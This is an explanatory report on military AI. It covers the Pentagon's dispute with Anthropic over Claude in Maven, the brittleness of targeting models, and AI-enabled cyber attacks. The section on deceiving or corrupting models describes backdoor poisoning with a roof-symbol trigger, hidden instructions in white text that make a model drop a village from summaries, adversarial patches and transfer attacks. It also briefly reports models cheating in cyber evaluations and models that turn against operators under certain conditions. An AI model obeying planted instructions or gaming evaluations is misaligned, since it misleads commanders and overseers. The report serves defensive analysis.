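Until 2026 all of Maven's language-model functions relied on Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. In November 2024 Palantir announced the partnership that brought Claude to those networks, and the Pentagon signed a further contract with Anthropic in July 2025.

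When that contract was being renegotiated, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on a Friday to agree. When it did not, he wrote that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). The Pentagon formally decided on 3 March to label the company a "supply chain risk". By then the Iran war had begun, and the Pentagon was reportedly using Claude in it through Maven.

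The government argues that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a military operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). It told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms of use. Anthropic says the government punished it for its usage limits and for speaking publicly about them. Seventeen former national security officials who support the company say Hegseth announced the decision before producing reasons for it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

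Hegseth made the designation under two separate laws, and the courts reached different results on them. In August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic under one law and found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority required only that Hegseth's decision be reasonable, but the dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The court considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates.

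The Washington ruling therefore keeps the exclusion in force for Pentagon work. In October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. In the latest reported step, on 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

The Pentagon had depended on a single AI supplier that it could not replace quickly. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not simply turn on other models, because connecting them to classified systems takes a lot of work. Trump's order allowed six months for the change. Defense One (2026) reports that going from a public call for proposals to permission to operate on Pentagon networks can take 18 months. A supplier starting from nothing could therefore miss the deadline by a year, so only one already well into this process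 could help in time.

A headquarters that switches to a new AI model has to test its saved routines as well as get the model approved. Palantir says its software can use many different models, which should make the new one easier to connect. But two models can respond differently to the same instruction. If a headquarters has 200 saved routines and the new model handles 97 percent of them correctly, six will go wrong, and the staff have to test all 200 to find them.

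Maven would still have worked in part without Claude, because its map, data feeds and computer-vision models are separate from it. An anonymous official quoted in a book on Maven said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, a staff that handled 50 targets in a given time with both technologies would handle 10 without the language model and one with neither. No published measurement confirms either figure.

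SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their models on classified networks. When CSIS published its analysis, it was unclear which of these models, if any, would be added to Maven. OpenAI, xAI and Google models are available on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, but this does not show that they have replaced Claude in targeting.

Using several suppliers would give the Pentagon some protection against both dangers in this dispute, that a model refuses a task or that the government bans it. But three models that all reach the user through Palantir's platform would all become unavailable if the platform failed. The Pentagon could also keep a fixed copy of a model and test every update before installing it, which would reduce the risk of unwanted changes from the supplier. The copy would gradually become out of date, and it would still refuse the tasks the supplier had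 trained it to refuse.

### Central and local computing

Putting the computers near the troops reduces dependence on distant data centres but limits what the software can do. A central site can combine feeds from a whole region and run the largest models, and engineers can update everything in one place. A brigade has room for only a few servers, which need generator fuel and have to move with the headquarters.

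The table compares the two for a unit that has lost its outside links but still has local power, an older model and the data it last received.

| Task | What the unit can still do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Find a route | Use stored maps and terrain | Learn that a bridge outside its view has gone |
| Recognise targets | Label vehicles in video from its own drones | Get a model that engineers have retrained for new vehicles or decoys |
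| Follow friendly forces | Track troops within local radio range | See where neighbouring units have moved |
| Plan an attack | Assign its own guns and drones | Call on aircraft, or learn of new restrictions on targets |
| Search documents | Question a small language model about stored orders | Include intelligence that arrived elsewhere after the cut-off |

How quickly old data loses its value depends on what it describes. If targets of one type stay in place for an average time *T* and leave at random, the chance that one is still there after time *t* is

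P = e^(−t/T)

A missile launcher that stays in place for two hours on average has a 61 percent chance of still being there an hour after the last report, but only a 5 percent chance after six hours. Bunkers do not move, so a disconnected unit can keep attacking fixed targets from its stored list, though it should first check for civilians and friendly troops. It can attack mobile targets only if its own sensors detect them.

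Even a very poor link is useful for small messages. A language model with 70 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, fills 35 gigabytes. At one megabit a second, sending the model takes more than three days, while sending the positions of 5,000 vehicles, at 100 bytes each, takes four seconds. Units should therefore carry their models with them and save the link for positions, orders and warnings.

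Local copies bring security problems. An enemy may have to find dozens of small computers instead of a few large buildings, but it can capture one, and a copy that has been offline for a month lacks that month's security patches. Disconnected copies can also come to hold different information. Two headquarters may each send a drone at the same howitzer, or one may mark a village as empty while the other records civilians there. When the link returns, somebody has to decide which entry is right, since the newer one is not always more accurate.

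The July exercise at Fort Irwin in California provides a little evidence on how soldiers cope. Axios reports that some temporarily lost access to parts of NGC2 because of connection problems. Others kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use the tablets. In its own account, the Army praises the variety of communications links but gives no figures for how well a unit fought without them.

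## How AI models are deceived or corrupted

A headquarters can act on wrong answers from an AI model even when its communications links, computers and software suppliers are intact. The model's output depends on the examples it learned from and the data it receives in use. An enemy can sometimes influence both without breaking into a military network, and a change in the weather can do similar harm.

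Errors enter in four main ways. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Sensor deception changes what a camera or radar picks up. Data poisoning corrupts the training data, or reference data such as stored maps. Hidden instructions are commands that an enemy plants in text for a language model to process. Sensor deception has two rows in the table because an adversarial example (an input altered to make a model misinterpret it) requires far more knowledge than a decoy.

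| Failure | What the attacker must know or reach | What the commander sees | Defence that helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Nothing, though an enemy can cause it by changing vehicles or tactics | Too few targets, or confident wrong labels | Fresh local images, retraining and spot checks by people |
| Decoy or camouflage | How the real target looks to the sensor | A normal-looking target, or empty ground | A second type of sensor, such as radar or thermal imaging |
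| Adversarial example | The model or a similar one, and a surface the camera will view | A wrong label on something a person would recognise | A person who looks at the image itself |
| Data poisoning | Training images, labels, stored maps or the model file | Good test results, then errors in particular situations | Records of where data came from, and tight control over changes |
| Hidden instructions | Any text that the model will read | A fluent summary with something false or missing | Limits on what the model can do, and links to the original text |

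### New terrain, weather and tactics

A US Air Force test shows how sharply a model's accuracy can drop outside its training data. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson described the test in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program performed well when its sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile from a slant. It was then given data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. On that data, the program was correct about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence.

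Military Times dates the test to 2021 and says the low score came in "real conditions". Simpson described a narrower change, to the sensor, angle and number of missiles. Because all three changed together, the test doesn't show which lowered the score most. Simpson also didn't say how many images were used.

False confidence also makes errors harder to filter out. If a headquarters saved time by hiding every label with a confidence below 80 percent, it would remove few of the errors if the program rated most of its labels near 90 percent. A model's confidence score also comes from its training and does not necessarily fall when an image is unlike anything in the training data.

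Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that produced the Maven Smart System, has repeatedly had the same problem since 2017. In a trial in the Middle East that year, its software identified people, cars and buildings correctly about 60 percent of the time, rising to about 80 percent after just over a week of updates, according to UAS Vision. In Somalia, more than half of the software's detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven.

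Another review of the book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), says that the models' success rate dropped from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Manson told The Wire China that the algorithms then failed in Ukraine, where they could not recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, so they were no help in assessing strikes. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent, but recovered after the Americans collected new satellite images of Russian tanks and had the suppliers retrain the algorithms.

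The recovery shows that retraining works, but it needs time and images of the enemy's actual equipment. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. A force can photograph an enemy's ships in peacetime, but it cannot photograph wartime damage or improvised armour until the war has begun. Developers can fill some gaps with synthetic images, though these may leave out the features that make the new setting different.

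Most of these figures are several years old, and current models are probably better. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from a Washington think tank, calls computer vision mature and says the remaining problem is adoption. It points to detecting changes across wide areas and tracking objects such as ships and launchers. The claim is more convincing for change detection, which compares a place with earlier images of it, than for recognising equipment in a new theatre. The US military began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels, and an algorithm can now recognise a Chinese destroyer, but Manson says accuracy is "not where anyone would want it to be". On boats with only one camera, even a drop of sea spray can interfere with tracking.

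### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate model produces mostly false alerts when targets are rare. Suppose a drone passes over 1,000 objects, of which 10 are targets. Its model detects 90 percent of the targets and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the other objects. It flags 9 targets and about 50 of the 990 harmless objects, so only about 15 percent of its alerts are correct.

The same model classifies 95 percent of the objects correctly. A model that never flagged anything would classify 99 percent of them correctly, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of how useful a model is.

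This also makes the Maven percentages hard to compare. The Somalia figure is the share of alerts that were wrong. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* relays Bloomberg's figures for how often objects were identified successfully in tests, about 60 percent for Maven and 84 percent for human analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's advantage is speed. In one drone video, it detected a shepherd walking into view in less than a second, while an analyst took 40 seconds.

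*Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven was deployed in Ukraine, it still produced ten false detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 false detections, and an analyst who spent ten seconds on each would need almost three hours to dismiss them.

Human checking helps a great deal if people and software make different mistakes. In the worked example, suppose an analyst reviews every alert and has the same error rates as the model, but the analyst's errors are independent of the model's. About 8 real targets and 2 or 3 false ones remain, so about 77 percent of the approved targets are real. If the enemy adds 20 decoys that look exactly like targets to both the model and the analyst, about 16 of them pass both checks, and only about 30 percent of the approved targets are real.

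### Deception at the sensor

Decoys and camouflage are much older than AI, and using them against a model takes little technical knowledge. An enemy needs to know roughly what the sensor responds to, such as shape, heat or radar reflection. A painted canvas tank may fool an ordinary camera, but it needs a heater to fool a thermal one.

Adversarial examples exploit the way a model calculates its output. An image classifier converts pixel values into a score for each possible label. Someone with a copy of the model can calculate how to change each value slightly to lower the correct label's score. Each change has a tiny effect on the score, but the effects add up.

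A simplified image model might multiply each pixel value by a weight of 0.01, positive or negative, and add the results to produce a score. An image 224 pixels square has about 150,000 values across its three colours. If an attacker shifts every value by two brightness steps out of 255, choosing each direction so that the effects add up, the score changes by about 12. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change it by only 0.03. A model can therefore tolerate ordinary noise and still fail when an attacker makes changes too faint for a person to notice.

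On a battlefield, an attacker can usually change an object's appearance with paint or a printed panel but can't edit the image's pixels, and the image changes with distance, angle and light. The attack can still work in some physical settings. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues stuck black and white rectangles on a real stop sign. A classifier then classified it as a 45 mph speed-limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8 percent of video frames from a moving car. But the researchers had full access to the classifier, which recognised only American road signs.

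A military attacker would rarely have such complete access. It might capture a drone and extract the model, or practise on a similar open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Attacks developed on one model sometimes work on another, but less reliably than attacks developed on the target model itself. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, says on its *SABER* programme page that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. Decoys are therefore the more immediate danger. They need no copy of the model and can fool the human analyst too.

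Viewing a target from several angles makes both methods harder to use, because a flat panel that works from the front may fail from the side. Adding a different type of sensor helps even more. Both defences need more equipment and more links, and a small attack drone with one camera can use neither.

### What a robustness guarantee covers

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is accuracy under the worst allowed change to each input. If *f* is the model, *x* an input and *y* its correct label, the model earns credit for that input only if

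f(x + δ) = y for every allowed change δ

Suppose a model labels 95 of 100 images correctly, but for 40 of those 95, some allowed change to the image would produce a wrong label. Its ordinary accuracy is 95 percent and its robust accuracy is 55 percent. Testers who find a harmful change for only 20 of the 40 images would report a robust accuracy of 75 percent, so testing by attack tends to make a model look more robust than it is.

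A mathematical guarantee avoids this problem. In randomized smoothing, software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and chooses the label that the model gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), proved that the chosen label cannot change as long as the alteration to the image is smaller than

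R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here *R* is the guaranteed radius. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which each run from 0 to 1. The standard deviation of the noise is *σ*. The model gives the most common label on a noisy copy with a probability of at least *pA*, and each other label with a probability of at most *pB*. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 with a probability of 90 percent.

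With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1:

R = 0.25 × (1.28 − (−1.28)) ≈ 0.64

More noise also makes the image harder to label, so it does not always give a stronger guarantee. If σ doubles to 1 but pA falls to 0.6 and pB rises to 0.4, R drops to about 0.25. The software also has to run the model on many noisy copies of the image to estimate the two probabilities, which is a heavy load for the processor in a guidance module that costs less than $100.

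A radius of 0.64 is small. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,000 values in the earlier image, alters each value by less than half a brightness step. A printed panel that covers 50 by 50 pixels and alters each value by half its range produces a change of about 43, or 68 times the radius.

The guarantee does not protect against a decoy tank, because it covers only whether the label stays the same under small changes to the image, not whether the label is correct. If a model labels an inflatable tank as a real one, smoothing can certify that altering a few pixels will not change the wrong label. The guarantee also does not help when a model trained without snowy images mislabels one, because that error occurs without anyone altering the image.

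### Poisoned training and reference data

An attacker can poison a model by tampering with the data it learns from. The crude method is to mislabel many images, which lowers accuracy and should show up in tests. A backdoor is harder to find. The attacker adds images of vehicles with a chosen mark, such as a symbol on the roof, and labels those vehicles as civilian. The model performs normally on vehicles without the mark, so it passes a test in which the mark never appears.

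To do this, the attacker needs access to the images, the labels or the training software. Maven's early history suggests that many people can have such access. According to The Wire China, the programme first used volunteers from the armed forces to label images, and some of them scrawled expletives on the pictures when they got fed up. It then tried several companies, with mixed results. This was poor quality control, with no suggestion of sabotage, but a process that lets volunteers write on images would not reliably stop a careful saboteur.

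Random inspection catches large poisoning attacks much better than small ones. Suppose inspectors recheck 300 of 10,000 training images. If 100 images are poisoned, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 95 percent. If only 10 are poisoned, the chance is about 26 percent. In either case, the inspectors still have to notice that something is wrong with the image.

A small number of poisoned training documents can be enough to corrupt a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in any of them, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The main backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, so the experiment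 does not show that a few hundred documents could make a model misidentify targets selectively.

Retraining, the best remedy for distribution shift, gives an attacker another chance to poison the model. Engineers rushing to adapt a model to a new front have less time to check new images. An enemy could also place decoys where satellites will photograph them, so that analysts mislabel them as real vehicles. Reference data can be corrupted too. If someone shifts a stored map by 100 metres, a drone that navigates by matching camera images to the map will calculate a position 100 metres out, even though its model is working correctly.

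Digital signatures, records of each image's source and separate approval for every change make poisoning harder. A commander can also plant test questions with known answers. *DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) simulated a surveillance mission with ground vehicles, an AI agent and a human analyst, any of which an enemy might have compromised. The command centre mixed real tasks with bait, such as planted objects for the vehicles and known images for the analyst. When a member's trust score fell too low, the centre reinstalled the vehicle's software, retrained the AI agent or replaced the analyst.

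The paper's abstract reports mission success of about 80 percent under frequent attack, eight times the rate of the undefended baseline, but its list of contributions gives 60 percent. Either figure would be a large gain, but the simulation also supplied five spare vehicles, three spare AI agents and standby analysts. Bait tasks work best against a component that misbehaves often. A component with a backdoor triggered only by one roof symbol would pass every bait task that lacked the symbol.

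### Instructions hidden in text

A large language model receives its user's request and any accompanying documents as one stream of text. Developers train it to follow the user and to treat documents as information, but this training is not fully reliable. An enemy can therefore write a document that contains a command, for instance to leave one village out of any summary. If an officer uploads the document, or an AI agent retrieves it, the model may follow the command.

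The attacker only needs a way to get text in front of the model, not a copy of the model or access to the network. A social media post, a captured notebook or a message to a public reporting service might be enough. The instruction can be in white letters on a white page, so a person who opens the file sees nothing unusual. The commander then receives a well-written summary that omits the village, with no error message.

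Military software already has entry points for hidden instructions. According to CSIS, Maven has one tool that analyses documents users upload and another that gives assistants access to an organisation's own information and tools. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical system that combines intercepted messages, satellite images and civilians' social media posts into a ranked list of targets. An enemy can write such posts just as easily. These examples do not show that a hidden instruction has ever affected a military system, or that Maven lacks protection against one.

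A hidden instruction can do more damage than false information. When a model summarizes 100 reports, a false sighting in one of them may add one false item to the summary, but a hidden instruction that the model obeys may cause it to mishandle the other 99 reports as well.

Filters that search for suspicious text help, but an enemy can try many wordings. If a filter has a 99 percent chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 200 gets through is about 87 percent. Limiting the model's powers is a stronger defence. One model can read the untrusted text and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as place, time and type of vehicle, while a second model works from the form and never receives the original text. The form has no space for a command, but it can still contain a false sighting, and it omits any detail that does not fit a field.

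### Tests under battlefield conditions

DARPA has worked on such attacks for years. Homeland Security News Wire's *Aiding Evaluation of Adversarial AI Defenses* describes an earlier programme, GARD, which released test tools and datasets because the few existing methods for evaluating defences lacked rigour. The newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), covers complete vehicles, not just the model.

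According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), most demonstrations of these attacks have taken place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can examine the model's inner workings. The results may therefore exaggerate what an enemy could do to a moving vehicle in dust and smoke. They may also understate the danger, because an enemy can combine methods, such as by jamming one sensor and then showing a decoy to another.

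SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testing has focused too heavily on the model and neglected its surroundings, sensors, data links and the process used to build it. SABER plans four months of preparation, then nine months of exercises in which a red team, a group that plays the enemy, attacks uncrewed ground vehicles. It then plans another nine months of exercises with drones and a final stage to record the lessons.

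In February 2026, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract. If the 24 months began with that contract, the drone exercises would end around December 2027. Meanwhile, armed forces are fielding AI without good measurements of how often realistic attacks succeed.

### Whether the vulnerabilities are new

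The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that military AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, but that interference does more harm to a force that relies on AI to find targets and make decisions. The council also considers people the most vulnerable element, since they already fall for phishing and manipulation. The paper draws on interviews, a workshop and scenarios, which are good for collecting expert opinion but cannot measure how models fail.

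Rosen and Anderson-Samways disagree, saying that decision-support systems using the most advanced AI could fail in ways "qualitatively distinct from conventional software defects". Their examples include models that behave normally in tests but act against their operators under particular conditions. Researchers have observed these failures in experiments, but not in military operations. DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, likewise refers to "vulnerabilities unique to the use of AI".

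Even if no enemy could enter a force's networks, its AI models would still fail in unfamiliar terrain, mistake decoys for tanks and read public posts that contain hidden commands. Poisoning their training data would become much harder, but an enemy could still arrange scenes for satellites to photograph. Network security alone therefore leaves much of the problem unsolved, which is a reason not to treat these weaknesses as ordinary cyber risks.

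The council's supporters could fairly compare these attacks to older ones. Armies have always faced decoys, and hidden instructions resemble SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form. But the weaknesses in AI models are harder to fix. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, whereas nobody has an equally dependable way to make a language model treat a document purely as data. An engineer can often trace a conventional bug to a few lines of code and correct them, but a recognition error may depend on millions of parameters, and retraining to remove it can introduce others.

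The council is right that the attackers' aims are old, and the documented military failures came from unfamiliar conditions, not sophisticated attacks. But learned models need different remedies, which is a good reason to treat them as a separate engineering problem. Better network security would not have helped the algorithms that could not recognise objects in the Ukrainian snow. The council's advice that NATO keep rehearsed secondary systems would help with either kind of failure.

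## What a rival gains from advanced AI

Attacks on a force's networks, radio links and AI models usually require slow work by skilled people, such as searching software for flaws, working out which frequencies a drone is using, or comparing thousands of satellite images. Advanced AI can do part of this work faster and more cheaply, so a rival could attempt more attacks with the same number of experts. China is the main example because its companies build strong models and its armed forces have published thousands of requests for military AI.

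### Finding and exploiting software flaws

To take over a network, an attacker has to find a flaw in its software, write an exploit (code that uses the flaw to gain control), and repeat this from computer to computer until they reach something valuable. The most useful flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures these skills on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A newer version finished it in 6 of 10. The newer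 version also completed a second range, focused on industrial control equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*).

A harder range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that these two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* lists 11 out of 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A perfect score in 12 runs is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78 percent, but even that would be a large change from GPT-5.6 Sol's zero. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the typical run took 15.4 hours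 and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber rating, Critical, in September. A model gets this rating if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model used previously unknown flaws to break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. AISI's later results support the rating, which deserves some caution because OpenAI was assessing its own product.

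Faster exploit writing also makes slow repairs more dangerous. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw. Suppose a force takes 30 days to install a fix on all its vehicles. An attacker who needs 20 days to write the exploit has 10 days to use it, while one who needs one day has 29. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A headquarters might manage that, but a boat at sea with a poor connection often could not.

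### What the cyber tests leave out

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to investigate an intrusion. If such a team had a 10 percent chance each hour of noticing and removing an intruder, a 15.4-hour attack would succeed only about 20 percent of the time, and a 42.6-hour attack about 1 percent. Speed therefore helps an attacker avoid defenders as well as save money. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports a GPT-6.2 Astra run of 5 hours and 18 minutes, which would succeed 57 percent of the time against the same team.

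A router error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer computers, although they had no passwords. AISI had turned off one of Windows' main security features for technical reasons, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. These differences made the range easier to attack than many real networks, though the NCSC notes that some real networks are probably less secure than Zero Energy.

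Other limits make the results understate what the models can do. AISI says a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve performance, and it calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI also found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so testers have to check how a model reached its goal before they count a success.

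Isolated weapons networks are the most important omission for military purposes. A missile battery's fire-control network may have no connection to the internet, so an attacker first needs an insider, an infected maintenance laptop or tampered parts. AI can help write the malicious code but cannot deliver it to an isolated network. The connected networks around a weapon are much easier to reach. The KA-SAT attackers, for example, needed access only to a management network. Logistics systems, contractors' offices and software suppliers are similar targets, and the AISI results are more relevant to them than to the weapons.

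### Jamming that adapts to the signal

Frequency hopping forces an ordinary jammer to spread its power across many channels. A follower jammer instead listens for each hop and then puts all its power on that channel, which cancels the benefit of hopping for the rest of the hop. The share of each hop that it can jam is

F = 1 − (r + d)/T

where *T* is the time the radio spends on one channel, *r* the time the jammer takes to detect the signal and retune, and *d* the extra travel time of a signal that goes by way of the jammer. At 100 hops a second, *T* is 10 milliseconds. If the jammer reacts in 2 milliseconds and the detour is 3 km, which adds only 0.01 milliseconds, it can jam about 80 percent of each hop. At 1,000 hops a second, *T* is 1 millisecond and the same jammer is always too late.

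Machine learning helps a jammer more with unfamiliar signals than with follower jamming, which does not require AI. A conventional jammer compares signals with a stored library, so a new radio may defeat it until engineers update the library. A learning jammer could group unfamiliar signals by bandwidth and timing, try a type of interference, observe whether a targeted drone turns back, and repeat what works. By 2024, radio users in Ukraine already had to reprogram or replace their sets every few weeks or months, and adaptive jamming could shorten that interval.

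Advanced AI would not make jamming unbeatable. A jammer that learns still can't predict a hopping sequence generated by strong encryption, and learning doesn't increase its transmitter power. If 40 drones are using different channels, the jammer has to divide its power among them or let some through. It also needs quiet moments to listen, and an opponent can mislead it with dummy signals. In January 2026, Schwennesen's team found that Russian units were relying on broadband noise, which suggests that they were not yet getting much from adaptive jamming.

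### Finding headquarters in large data sets

A headquarters produces many small clues, including radio traffic, heat from generators, vehicle tracks and signals from soldiers' phones. One clue proves little, but software can combine several of them for every building in a region. Each clue has a likelihood ratio *L*, which is the share of headquarters that show the clue divided by the share of other buildings that do. If the clues are independent, then

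new odds = old odds × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

Suppose one building in 1,000 is a headquarters, so the odds that a given building is one start at 1 to 999. If 80 percent of headquarters and 5 percent of other buildings produce a certain kind of radio traffic, detecting that traffic multiplies the odds by 16. Vehicle movements that are 6 times as common at headquarters and generator heat that is 5 times as common raise the odds to 480 to 999, or a probability of about 32 percent. A fourth clue that is 10 times as common raises the probability to 83 percent. The same method can find radio relays and satellite terminals.

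China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) is looking for tools of this kind. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published for suppliers in 2023 and 2024. One was for "automatic correlation of multi-source intelligence based on target location", and others were for ways to combine satellite, radar and drone data. Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, fixing and tracking targets, the early steps of the kill chain.

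Deception exploits the assumption that the clues are independent. A decoy site with a transmitter, running generators and parked trucks produces three false clues, which the formula counts as separate confirmations. A force can also place its antennas a few kilometres from its staff, or split the headquarters into several small groups, but those groups need more links between them, which produce new clues.

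### Why an attack on one model can work on another

An attack that a rival develops on a stand-in model can work on its opponent's model because models that learn the same task from similar images often rely on similar features. If two models both recognise tanks partly by the outline of the turret, a pattern that disguises the outline may cause both to misidentify the tank.

The simplified image model from the previous section shows how little similarity this requires. An attacker who knew whether each of its weights was positive or negative could change its score by about 12 with shifts in the pixel values too faint for a person to notice. Now suppose the attacker designs those shifts on a stand-in model whose weights have the same sign as the target's for a fraction *a* of the values. The change in the target's score is about

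12 × (2a − 1)

If the signs agree for 60 percent of the values, the score changes by about 2.4, which is a fifth of the full effect but about 80 times the effect of random noise. If they agree for only half, none of the effect transfers. Whether 2.4 is enough to change the label depends on how clear the original image was.

An attacker can improve the odds by designing a pattern that works on several stand-in models, since it is then more likely to exploit something they all share. The odds are best when the opponent has adapted an open-weight model for military use, because the adapted version usually keeps most of the original's behaviour, and worse when the model learned from classified radar data. The attacker also gets little feedback, because a painted vehicle that survives may have deceived the software or simply escaped notice. Keeping models and training data secret therefore provides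 some protection but cannot replace testing.

### How a rival gets access

A rival can obtain advanced AI in several ways, and most of them also require chips.

| Route | What the rival gets | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Own development | Models it controls fully and can train for military tasks | Shortages of chips, data or engineers |
| Open-weight models | A private copy, with safeguards it can remove | Almost none after release |
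| Distillation | Some of a stronger model's skills | Limits on accounts, and refusals to answer |
| Theft of weights | The stronger model itself | The developer's security |
| Buying chips | The computing to train and run models | Export controls and limited domestic supply |

In distillation, developers send many questions to a stronger model and train their own model on the answers. This is cheaper than discovering the skills independently, but the new model learns only what the answers contain. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may be one reason Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is weak at writing exploits. That would make sense if the American models refused most requests for exploits and so provided few examples to copy. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in a test of attempts to get round its cyber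 safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the complete file and enough chips can run the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A thief with a connection of one gigabit a second could copy it in about 2.2 hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the computers that hold the weights to one megabit a second, the same theft takes about 93 days, which gives the security team far more time to notice. The thief could run the model without the developer's monitoring but would still lack the methods for building the next one.

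### How far open models trail closed ones

The most direct measurement comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In mid-2026 the best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. The research group Epoch AI puts a newer model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The two groups use different tests, so their figures are not evidence that the gap has widened again.

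How large a difference in ability a gap in months represents depends on how fast models are improving. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a leading model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lead of 4 to 7 months means the closed model can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

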